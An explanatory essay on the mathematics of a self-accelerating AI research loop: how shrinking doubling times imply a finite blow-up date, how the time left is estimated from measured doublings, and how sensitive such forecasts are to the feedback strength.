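# Shrinking doubling times and the time left in a self-accelerating AI research loop

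## What a shrinking doubling time implies

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems do that research faster, so progress accelerates. In many mathematical models of this process, each doubling of AI capability takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. All the remaining doublings then fit into a finite number of months, and the lengths of two successive doublings are enough to estimate that number.

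The doubling time is the calendar time that software quality, written A, takes to double. A is the amount of AI capability or research labour that a fixed stock of computing hardware yields. Suppose a data centre can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers today, and a year from now better software lets the same chips run the equivalent of 2,000. A has then doubled, with a doubling time of one year.

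### Constant and shrinking doublings

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. If each doubling is shorter than the last, it grows faster than exponentially. The doubling ratio, q, is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before, and the simplest case of shrinking doubling times is a constant q below 1. The table compares a constant doubling time of twelve months with one that starts at twelve months and halves after each doubling (q = 1/2). Both series start on 1 January 2027, an arbitrary date.

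| Doubling | A, as a multiple of its starting value | Date reached at a constant 12 months | Length of the doubling if q = ½ | Date reached if q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | January 2028 | 12 months | January 2028 |
| 2nd | 4 | January 2029 | 6 months | July 2028 |
| 3rd | 8 | January 2030 | 3 months | October 2028 |
| 4th | 16 | January 2031 | 6 weeks | mid-November 2028 |
| 5th | 32 | January 2032 | 3 weeks | early December 2028 |
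| 10th | 1,024 | January 2037 | 17 hours | 31 December 2028 |

The dates in the last column never reach 1 January 2029, however many rows one adds. Measured in multiples of the first doubling time, the elapsed time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on. Two terms add up to 1½, which is ½ short of 2, and three add up to 1¾, which is ¼ short. Each new term covers half of the remaining gap, so the sum comes as close to 2 as anyone likes but never passes it, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months.

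If each doubling time is a constant fraction of the previous one, growth is hyperbolic, and the idealised curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. A fraction close to 1 puts that date much further off.

Shrinking doubling times do not always add up to a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that the nth takes 12/n months. These times also fall towards zero, but their total, 12 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) months, grows without limit. Ten doublings take just under three years and a thousand take about seven and a half, but there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. Super-exponential growth is the wider term for any growth whose doubling times keep shrinking towards zero, whether or not they add up to a finite time.

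Human population is a historical case of shrinking doubling times. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rounded times of 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for successive doublings since the year 0. The ratios between successive doubling times are far from constant, but forecasters in 1960 still fitted a hyperbola to the population record and used it to predict the date when population would become infinite.

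### The research loop

The reason to expect shrinking doublings in AI is a feedback loop with three steps:

1. AI systems do research on AI: they write code, propose training methods and run experiments.
2. Some of that research succeeds, and A rises.
3. The same hardware now supplies more research labour, or better labour, which goes into the next round.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a workforce that expands itself. People still supply part of the labour, so a given percentage rise in A raises total research labour by a smaller percentage. In the limiting case of full automation, AI systems do all AI research work and research labour grows in proportion to A.

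A loop like this can run without accelerating. Each improvement adds researchers, but the next improvement may also need more of them, and whether the loop accelerates depends on which effect is larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates two kinds of diminishing returns. "Fishing out" means that ideas get harder to find. In virtually every field that researchers have studied, sustaining the same rate of progress takes more effort as the technology advances. "Stepping on toes" is the waste from adding people in parallel, since two teams may duplicate work or wait on each other's results.

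Economists summarise the contest in one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort since the field began, doubles once. For progress to accelerate, Davidson and his co-authors write, each doubling of the inputs must take less time than the previous one, although it is twice as large. The following cases assume full automation and ignore duplication. If r is 1, a doubling of cumulative effort doubles A and therefore the workforce. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but twice as many workers do it, so it takes as long as the last. If r is 2, the workforce quadruples while the work only doubles, so the time halves. If r is ½, the workforce grows by only about 40 per cent while the work doubles, so progress slows even though the researchers are all machines that keep improving.

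The threshold is therefore r = 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal derivation, in which each additional per cent of cumulative research raises the growth rate of technology by (r − 1) per cent. At r = 1.2, the increase is 0.2 per cent, which is small but compounds. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

### From Good to Moravec

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Good expected such a machine by 2000. Good's argument contains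 no rates, so it is consistent with an explosion that takes a century or one that takes a month.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that this pace depended on the size of the computer science community, and that machines of human ability could join that community. When the machines' capacity equals that of the human scientists, the community has doubled and the halving time drops from four years to two. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more machine scientists, who reduce the cost of computing further.

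In Solomonoff's equations, the community reaches infinite size at a date that depends on spending. If each year's budget would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the entire human community, that date is 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Exact integration of the equation gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years.) Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

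In the best-known version of the argument, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole series four years. Ord (2026) credits this series to Solomonoff in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Solomonoff's 1985 paper does not contain the series in that form, but its equations lead to the same pattern. Once the machine community is large, its growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers quotes the familiar wording from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked it obsolete.

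In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling of speed takes two "subjective years of work", meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Researchers who run twice as fast finish that work in one calendar year, and researchers who run four times as fast finish it in six months. The series therefore assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. It also assumes that no part of the work has to wait for a factory or for an experiment that can't be sped up.

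In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much of this speed-up is needed for a finite blow-up date. He first assumed that every increment of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. Speed then grows exponentially if people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, but if computers produce it, speed equals −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. Speed is then 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −½ and 4 at t = −¼, which is the halving series again. In the case Moravec considered most realistic, people and computers work side by side. Speed follows the people-only exponential for a long time and then bends upwards, and the computers' contribution equals the people's exactly one old doubling time before the blow-up date.

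Moravec thought the assumption of a constant factor was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it in stages. The equations still gave a finite date when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when it grew in proportion to knowledge. The boundary lay between these two cases, in a range where Moravec had expected no finite date.

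Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, came close to locating the boundary between growth that becomes infinite at a finite date and growth that does not. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, it becomes infinite after 1 unit of time when the power is 2, after 10 units when it is 1.1 and after 100 units when it is 1.01. The date gets later as the power approaches 1, but any power above 1 produces one. To find faster-than-exponential growth with no such date, Moravec had to replace the power of x with x multiplied by (1 + log x). This produces very nearly the 12/n series above. If the logarithmic factor is squared, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n², and x again becomes infinite at a finite date.

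Ord gives the threshold from this work. The nth generation of machines must be faster than the first by a factor greater than n · log n · log log n · …, where each further term adds another nested logarithm. A speed-up proportional to n is too slow, but one proportional to n² is more than enough. The halving series, in which machines double in speed every generation, far exceeds this threshold. By the hundredth generation, its machines would be faster than the first by a factor of more than 10²⁹, while the product of the first three terms would be about 700.

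Any forecast of a finite date also has a weakness, because the threshold concerns how a series behaves for ever, and no finite run of observations can settle that. Doublings of 12, 6 and 4 months could belong to a series with a blow-up date or to one without. Ord argues that growth without a blow-up date deserves more attention than it gets, partly because a real loop has a generation time, the time one trip round it takes, which is unlikely to fall to zero. The finite sum therefore depends on the assumption that the doubling ratio will stay constant.

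### What the infinity means

Hardly anyone who works with these models expects a quantity to become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations", conceded that infinity was "a bit high", and settled for a growth factor of at least 100 within eleven years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares them to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists take to show where a theory stops applying, not as a reason to discard it.

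Some growth economists go further and reject hyperbolic growth altogether. Sandberg cites a paper in which an equation for the growth of knowledge is acceptable only if it meets two conditions: knowledge must never become infinite in finite time, and, traced backwards, it must reach zero only in the infinite past. Among equations in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, only the exponential one meets both. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever. A hyperbola can fit the present and the near future well and fail later, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that eventually runs out of food. Sandberg's view seems better, provided that the hyperbola is fitted to data and the forecaster does not rely on the stretch just before it becomes infinite.

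In the table, the blow-up date is only 17 hours away when A has grown a thousandfold, so the time until a thousandfold improvement is almost the same as the time until infinity. But suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The real curve then leaves the hyperbola in mid-November 2028, six weeks before the blow-up date, with A at 16 times its starting value. A modest lower limit on doubling times therefore barely changes the date at which the model fails, but greatly changes the level of A at that date. The blow-up date is useful as a deadline by which something outside the equation must be determining A's growth.

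An observer would have much less data than a full table. Suppose A has doubled every twelve months for several years, and the latest doubling took ten months. Let d0 be the length of the last doubling at the old pace and d1 the length of the first shorter one. If the shortening is real and each later doubling time shrinks by the same proportion, how many months remain?

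## Computing the time left after the first shortened doubling

If every later doubling is also 10/12 as long as the one before it, the three doublings after the ten-month one take 8.3, 6.9 and 5.8 months. Those three and all the doublings after them take 50 months in total. This calculation assumes only that the ratio stays constant. The usual reason to expect this is a growth law that economists use for research, which also relates the ratio to quantities that people have tried to measure.

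### The growth law

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the law as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which software quality, A, rises. E is effective research labour, meaning all human and AI researchers at work, weighted by how much research each can do. The exponents λ and β are constants.

Their meaning is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, the proportional increase in A per unit of time:

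growth rate = E^λ · A^(−β)

Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two kinds of diminishing returns. "Stepping on toes" puts λ below 1, and "fishing out" puts β above 0. Doubling A with the same labour divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, each doubling takes a fixed-size team twice as long as the last.

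The growth rate holds steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of labour therefore supports λ/β doublings of A, and this ratio is the returns to research effort, r.

Chan and colleagues represent full automation by setting E = kA, where k is a constant. They consider two ways A might rise. If better software reduces the computing power needed to run AI systems, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E also doubles. If better software instead makes training more efficient, the developer gets a more capable system rather than more systems. E is then proportional to A only if the effective number of researchers scales linearly with the gain in capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". They also leave out any shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

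Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

The growth rate is now c · A^ε. Each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last:

q = 2^(−ε)

This expression does not depend on the level of A. A doubling from 1 to 2 shortens the next doubling by the same fraction as a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 does, so the ratio between successive doubling times is constant, as the sum requires. If ε is zero, q is 1 and growth is exponential. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

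The calculation depends heavily on the step E = kA. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* generalises this step by letting the labour from a fixed stock of chips rise as A^η. If AI systems do all the work, the feedback exponent becomes ηλ − β. With the values Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the exponent is 0.39 when η = 1. When η = ½, it is −0.31 and progress slows down. When η = 2, it is 1.79 and each doubling takes less than a third as long as the one before.

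### Why r does not fix the doubling ratio

The threshold r = 1 corresponds to ε = 0, but r is a ratio of two exponents and ε is their difference, so they carry different information:

ε = λ − β = β(r − 1)

Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree about the date by years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a version of the law in which experiments need a fixed stock of computing hardware as well as labour. Extra labour then contributes less, so its exponent falls from λ to a smaller number, p. The paper's median estimates are p = 0.3 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2 and ε = 0.05. If r stays at 1.2 but β is 1.01, ε becomes 0.202, about four times as large.

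| | r | β | ε | q | All doublings, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.966 | 132 months |
| Same r, larger β | 1.2 | 1.01 | 0.202 | 0.869 | 34 months |

The same r gives eleven years in one case and less than three in the other. Davidson and Houlden make the point themselves: r settles whether progress accelerates, and p helps to settle how quickly. (They would not run their own model out to infinity as the table does, because they let r fall as software approaches a ceiling.)

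Part of the difficulty is that A has no natural unit, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out. Suppose one analyst tracks A and another tracks A². Whenever A doubles, A² quadruples, so the second analyst sees two doublings where the first sees one. The second analyst therefore finds twice the growth rate and half the β and ε, but the same r. Historical data can determine r directly, but β only relative to a chosen measure.

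The blow-up date does not depend on that choice, provided that d0 and ε refer to the same measure. Someone who combined the second analyst's doubling time with the first analyst's ε would get half the correct remaining time. This mistake is easy to make because published doubling times use different measures. For example, Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of training efficiency at six months, then convert it to three months in units of parallel researchers, arguing that a more capable model is worth more than a second copy of the old one.

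A similar error can arise because r has two meanings. Ord writes the simple law as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is what we call 1 + ε here, but r also denotes the returns to research effort. The two values are almost equal in the numbers of Chan and colleagues, 1.39 for 1 + ε and 1.386 for the returns, because β is very close to 1. With the medians of Davidson and Houlden, 1 + ε is 1.05 and the returns are 1.2. Using the returns minus 1 in place of ε would then give 35 months instead of 132.

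### Summing the series

If the first doubling takes d0, the following ones take d0·q, d0·q², d0·q³ and so on. Call the total S. Multiplying S by q gives the same series without its first term, so S − qS = d0, and

S = d0 / (1 − q)

At the end of the first shortened doubling, the doublings still to come take d1·q, d1·q² and so on. By the same argument the remaining time is

R = d1·q / (1 − q)

An observer who has only the two lengths can put q = d1/d0 into this formula, which then simplifies to

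R = d1² / (d0 − d1)

For doublings of twelve and ten months this is 100/2, or 50 months.

The differential equation gives the same answer without any adding up of doublings. Consider the quantity A^(−ε), which shrinks as A grows. Its rate of change is −ε · A^(−ε−1) · dA/dt, and putting in the growth law reduces this to −εc, a constant. So A^(−ε) falls along a straight line, and when it reaches zero, A is infinite. If A starts at A0, the line reaches zero after

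T = 1 / (ε · c · A0^ε)

The first doubling reduces A^(−ε) to q times its starting value, because 2^(−ε) = q. This covers a fraction 1 − q of the distance to zero. Since A^(−ε) falls at constant speed, the first doubling takes the same fraction of the total time T. So d0 = (1 − q)·T, or T = d0/(1 − q), as in the series.

The constant c scales every doubling time by the same factor, so it does not change q. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a developer that permanently moves a fixed share of its AI workforce away from capabilities research. This reallocation delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. With λ = 1.40, halving the workforce makes every doubling 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as long.

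### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use the law to estimate how long it would take for progress, measured by the growth rate of A, to become ten times as fast as today. They get the exponents λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 by averaging central estimates for three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

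Each doubling of A under full automation doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The net effect is a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The number of doublings needed for a tenfold growth rate is log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5. To avoid dealing with half a doubling, Chan and colleagues round up to nine and compute

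4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At ten times the original speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The table shows each of the nine doublings and continues the calculation to infinity, which Chan and colleagues do not do. It uses the unrounded value q = 0.763.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Months left to the blow-up date | A, relative to the start | Growth rate, relative to the start |
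|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 512 | 11.4 |

The whole series takes 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months. The first shortened doubling, in the second row, lasts 3.4 months instead of 4.5, and 11.1 months remain when it ends. By then A has only quadrupled and progress is 1.7 times as fast as at the start, yet 42 per cent of the total time has gone.

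Two of the inputs are questionable. The first is λ = 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although adding people in parallel should bring diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* restricts λ to at most 1 for that reason, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, though they say they know of no good evidence on it. If the ratio r = 1.386 is right but λ is really 1, then β is 0.72, ε is 0.28, and the series takes 25.6 months instead of 19.0. With λ at 0.6, it takes 41 months. The 19-month figure is therefore probably too short, though a lower λ with the same r does not change whether the curve blows up.

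The length of the first doubling is also doubtful, but correcting it would change the result in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues assume that the first fully automated doubling takes 4.5 months, the same as with today's mix of people and AI. A company that suddenly replaced its researchers with a far larger automated workforce might speed up at once, before any feedback had time to act. Davidson and Houlden include such a jump. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Every doubling time in the series is proportional to the first, so an eightfold jump at the start would cut the total from 19.0 months to 2.4, a bigger change than any plausible correction to λ would make. Whether the calculation should include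 a jump depends on how gradually automation arrives. If AI systems take over the work gradually, the measured doubling time will already reflect much of the speed-up by the time they take over the last human task.

### Time left and current speed

The straight line in the differential equation also yields a rule for updating the estimate as progress goes on. At any moment the remaining time is A^(−ε)/(εc). Since the growth rate is c · A^ε, this is the same as

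R = 1 / (ε × current growth rate)

The time left is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, so when progress is m times as fast as at the start, 1/m of the original time is left. Half the time has passed when progress is twice as fast, and nine tenths when it is ten times as fast.

The rule holds for any positive ε, whether the total is one year or a hundred. In the worked example, it gives the exact time to a tenfold speed-up as 0.9 × 19.0, or 17.1 months, without rounding up to nine doublings. How far A has risen by then does depend on ε. For the growth rate to rise by a factor of m, A must grow by a factor of m^(1/ε). For a tenfold speed-up, that factor is about 370 when ε is 0.39. When ε is 0.05 it is 10²⁰, far more than anyone expects from software alone, so progress would probably stop following the weak-feedback curve long before it became ten times as fast.

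The rule also lets someone estimate the remaining time without knowing ε. Suppose that the growth rate has risen by a factor of m over the past T months, and that the feedback loop was already running throughout. The time left at the start of that period was R + T, and R is 1/m of it. Solving for R gives

R = T / (m − 1)

If progress has doubled in speed over the past twelve months, another twelve months remain. If it has tripled in speed, six months remain, and if it has sped up by only 20 per cent, 60 months remain. Between the end of the first doubling in the table and the end of the third, 6.1 months pass and the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.72. The formula gives 6.1/0.72, or about 8.4 months, which agrees with the table's third row.

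One can do the same thing on paper by converting the growth rate on each date into a doubling time, the time A would take to double if that rate held, and plotting it against the date. On a hyperbolic curve these points lie on a straight line that reaches zero on the blow-up date. With ε = 0.39, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.27 months each month. A plot that flattens as it falls is a sign that the curve is not hyperbolic or that ε is getting smaller.

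Li and colleagues express the remaining time as a fixed multiple of the current doubling time. For ε = 0.39, the multiple is 1/(1 − q), or 4.22. They conclude that a plan based on this model should depend on the current doubling time rather than a calendar date. For example, work on a safeguard that takes twelve months to build must start by the time doublings take 12/4.22, or 2.8 months, and earlier to allow for luck in the timing of discoveries. In the worked example, the third doubling is already shorter than 2.8 months.

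### Infinity or a finite target

Each remaining time so far runs to the blow-up date. Often the question of interest is when A reaches some definite level, such as a thousand times its starting value. Because A^(−ε) falls along a straight line, the time until A has grown by a factor of M is

total time × (1 − M^(−ε))

The table applies this formula with a first doubling of 4.5 months, for the two feedback exponents that have come up.

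| Growth in A | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14.9 months | 14.4 months | 11.3 months |
| 1,000 times | 44.8 months | 38.6 months | 17.7 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 89.7 months | 65.9 months | 18.9 months |
| Infinite | never | 132.1 months | 19.0 months |

With ε = 0.39, it hardly matters whether we measure the time to a large target or to the blow-up date. A grows a thousandfold by month 17.7, and all further growth happens in the last 1.3 months before the blow-up. The thousandfold target comes 9.8 months after the end of the first shortened doubling, and the blow-up date comes 11.1 months after it.

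With ε = 0.05, half of the eleven years still remains when A has grown a millionfold. The feedback shortens the first thousandfold increase by only about six months compared with no acceleration. A forecast of "eleven years left" on this curve would make large improvements seem further away than they are, since software a thousand times better would arrive in a little over three years.

A tenfold target is less sensitive to the feedback than either, because A has to grow for a while before the feedback has much effect. The three columns give 11, 14 and 15 months. For small improvements, the current doubling time is more informative than ε.

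A finite target also avoids the last stretch of the curve, where the model is least reliable. The estimate still holds if the target lies below the level at which some limit takes effect, such as the maximum level of intelligence that Ord considers. Estimates are comparable only if they use the same endpoint. "Tenfold" often causes confusion because, in the worked example, a tenfold rise in A takes 11.3 months and a tenfold rise in its growth rate takes 17.1 months.

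### Which doubling time goes into the formula

"A doubles every 4.5 months" can mean two things when growth is accelerating. It can describe the initial growth rate, which would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant, or it can mean that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

Li and colleagues work out both readings for ε = 0.39. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month. If the curve starts at that rate, the rate rises during the first doubling, which therefore takes only 3.94 months, and the blow-up comes 16.65 months from the start. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the initial growth rate is lower and the blow-up comes after 19.00 months. The gap of 2.35 months is about half of one initial doubling time. It stays close to half for weaker feedback too, so its share of the forecast falls from sizeable to negligible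 as the forecast gets longer.

The differential equation gives a third number, 11.54 months, if someone enters 1/4.5 as the growth rate and forgets the factor ln 2. This mistake treats 4.5 months as the time in which A grows by a factor of 2.72 instead of 2.

Chan and colleagues sum a series whose first term is 4.5 months, so their calculation follows the second reading. Li and colleagues show that the calculation can also be interpreted as describing progress that arrives in separate jumps, each of which doubles A, with the pace changing only at a jump. The old pace then holds until the first jump, and the whole process takes 19.00 months on average. If progress comes through many small improvements that each feed back at once, the length approaches 16.65 months. The 4.5 months is an average measured over a period of fairly steady growth, so it describes a rate, and 16.65 is the better figure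 if the loop responds smoothly. The better figure is 19.00 if each new generation of AI is about twice as good as the last and research speeds up only when the new one takes over.

The same ambiguity has a much larger effect for an observer who starts from the first shortened doubling. The opening calculation used twelve and ten months as successive terms of a geometric series with ratio q = 10/12, which gave 50 months left. That is correct if the pace changes in steps, once per doubling. It is also correct on a smooth curve if the twelve-month doubling was already part of the acceleration, but then the doubling before it should have taken 14.4 months, and the observer's record shows steady twelve-month doublings.

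Suppose instead that growth was steady until the end of the last twelve-month doubling and that a smooth feedback loop started then. The next doubling begins at the old rate and ends at a higher one, and its length of ten months averages over the two. Only part of the speed-up is visible in it, so q must be lower than 10/12. The differential equation gives the relation

d1/d0 = (1 − q) / ln(1/q)

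For d1/d0 = 10/12, the solution is q ≈ 0.69 and the remaining time is about 22 months, less than half the 50 months the simple formula gives. The formula always gives at least twice the true remaining time for a smooth loop that starts at the end of d0. In the worked example, where a steady doubling time of 4.5 months is followed by a doubling of 3.94 months, the formula gives 28 months left, but the true figure is 12.7 months.

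The observer can distinguish the two cases by the length of the next doubling, which is 8.3 months if the pace changes in steps and 6.9 months if it changes smoothly. By the end of that doubling, the observer has seen two doublings under the feedback, and the ratio of their lengths, d2/d1, equals q in either case. The formula then gives 42 months left if the pace changes in steps and 15 months if it changes smoothly.

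## How much the answer changes with the strength of the feedback

A two-week error in one doubling time can move the blow-up date by more than a year. For doublings of twelve and ten months, the formula R = d1²/(d0 − d1) gives 50 months left. If the second doubling took ten and a half months, it gives 73.5 months, and if it took nine and a half, 36. The result is this sensitive because the denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Strong feedback makes that difference large, so the same error changes the result much less. After doublings of twelve and six months, 6 months remain, and making the second doubling two weeks shorter or longer changes that to 4.7 or 7.7 months.

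### From the feedback exponent to the time left

The formula R = d1·q/(1 − q) is easier to study with the feedback exponent in place of the doubling ratio. Since q = 2^(−ε), dividing by d1 gives

R/d1 = 1 / (2^ε − 1)

When ε is small, 2^ε is close to 1 + ε ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so

R/d1 ≈ 1 / (ε ln 2)

Halving the strength of a weak feedback therefore roughly doubles the wait. The approximation is too high by about ½, and subtracting ½ brings it within 1 per cent of the exact value for any ε up to 0.39.

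The table gives exact values, assuming that the last doubling at the old pace took 4.5 months and that the pace changes once per doubling. The months left are counted from the end of the first shortened doubling.

| ε | q | R/d1 | Months left | Error in R from a 1% error in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 13.9 | 58.5 | 14.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.871 | 6.7 | 26.3 | 7.7% |
| 0.39 | 0.763 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 4.2% |
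| 0.7 | 0.616 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 2% |

The last column is 1/(1 − q), the derivative of log R with respect to log q with d1 held fixed. Since log R = log d1 + log q − log(1 − q), this derivative is 1 + q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q).

The error in R grows as ε shrinks because more of the remaining time falls in later doublings, whose lengths are more sensitive to q. The nth future doubling lasts d1·qⁿ, so a 1 per cent error in q changes the first by 1 per cent, the second by 2 per cent and the tenth by about 10 per cent. The error in R is the average of these percentages, weighted by the length of each doubling. With ε = 1, the next doubling takes half the remaining time and the next three take seven eighths, so the error in R stays small. With ε = 0.1, the next ten doublings take only half the remaining time. The other half comes after A has grown another thousandfold, so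 the forecast depends heavily on doublings far beyond any that people have experienced.

Under weak feedback, R is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so a 1 per cent error in ε changes R by about 1 per cent. But ε is the difference between two exponents, λ and β, so modest errors in them can cause a large percentage error in ε. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, ε is 0.39 and 11 months remain. If λ is 5 per cent too high and β 5 per cent too low, the true ε is about 0.27 and 18 months remain. With both errors reversed, 7.4 months remain. If the value used for λ were 1.11, so that ε was 0.1, the first pair of errors would make the true ε slightly negative, and there would be no blow-up date.

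### What a measured ratio can support

An estimate of q from two measured doubling times is affected by the errors in both. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 10 per cent, the two errors are independent, and the measured ratio is 0.763. These errors are invented for illustration, and the results are simple arithmetic, not a published estimate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the ratio has a standard error of about 14 per cent. Two standard errors either side give a range for q from 0.55 to 0.98. The time left is 1.2 times d1 at the lower end and 47 times d1 at the upper end. If d1 is 3.4 months, the time left ranges from four months to more than thirteen years.

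| Standard error of each doubling time | Two-sigma range of q | Range of R/d1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 to 0.98 | 1.2 to 47 |
| 5% | 0.66 to 0.87 | 1.9 to 6.8 |
| 2% | 0.72 to 0.81 | 2.6 to 4.2 |

The range in the first row extends 2 units below the central estimate of 3.2 and more than 43 above it. A symmetrical error in q always has this lopsided effect, because R grows faster and faster as q approaches 1. The table slightly understates the problem, because an overestimate of d1 raises both the ratio and the unit in which R/d1 measures the wait. The two effects add up when the observer converts the answer into months.

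When the feedback is weaker, doubling times must be measured more precisely to show that they are shrinking. At q = 0.763, the standard error of each doubling time must be below about 11 per cent for the two-sigma range of q to exclude 1, the value at which there is no acceleration. At q = 0.933, it must be below about 2.5 per cent.

Climate scientists have argued over the same algebra. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, studied the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would be about 1.2°C without feedbacks. If each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, the total is 1.2/(1 − f), just as the total length of all the doublings is d0/(1 − q). A small error in f changes the multiplier 1/(1 − f) by about 1/(1 − f)² times that error. In one of their illustrations, f has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13.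 The mean gives a warming of 3.4°C, while values of f two standard deviations below and above it give about 2°C and 13°C.

Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress on the underlying physics would not narrow the range of warming much. Hannart (2009) disputed this within the same framework, finding that a smaller spread in the feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in warming almost proportionally. The table above supports Hannart's finding for the time left in a research loop. Cutting the measurement error from 5 to 2 per cent makes the range of time left about a third as wide, and cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent narrows the range even more. Better measurements of q are therefore worth having, provided they are precise enough to keep the range of q away from 1.

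The comparison no longer holds when f or q reaches 1. Roe and Baker treat f ≥ 1 as an unphysical runaway, which they can rule out because the climate has not run away. But q ≥ 1 only means that AI progress is not accelerating, and nobody can exclude that in advance.

### The doubling ratio in published forecasts

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI systems will take over coding, and later all AI research, at a leading developer. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the model's 33 parameters could by itself move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is a doubling ratio for METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI system completes with a given success rate.

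The same forecasters had used such a ratio in the model behind *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The forecasters had attached no uncertainty to the 10 per cent, although it was among the numbers that most affected the model's results.

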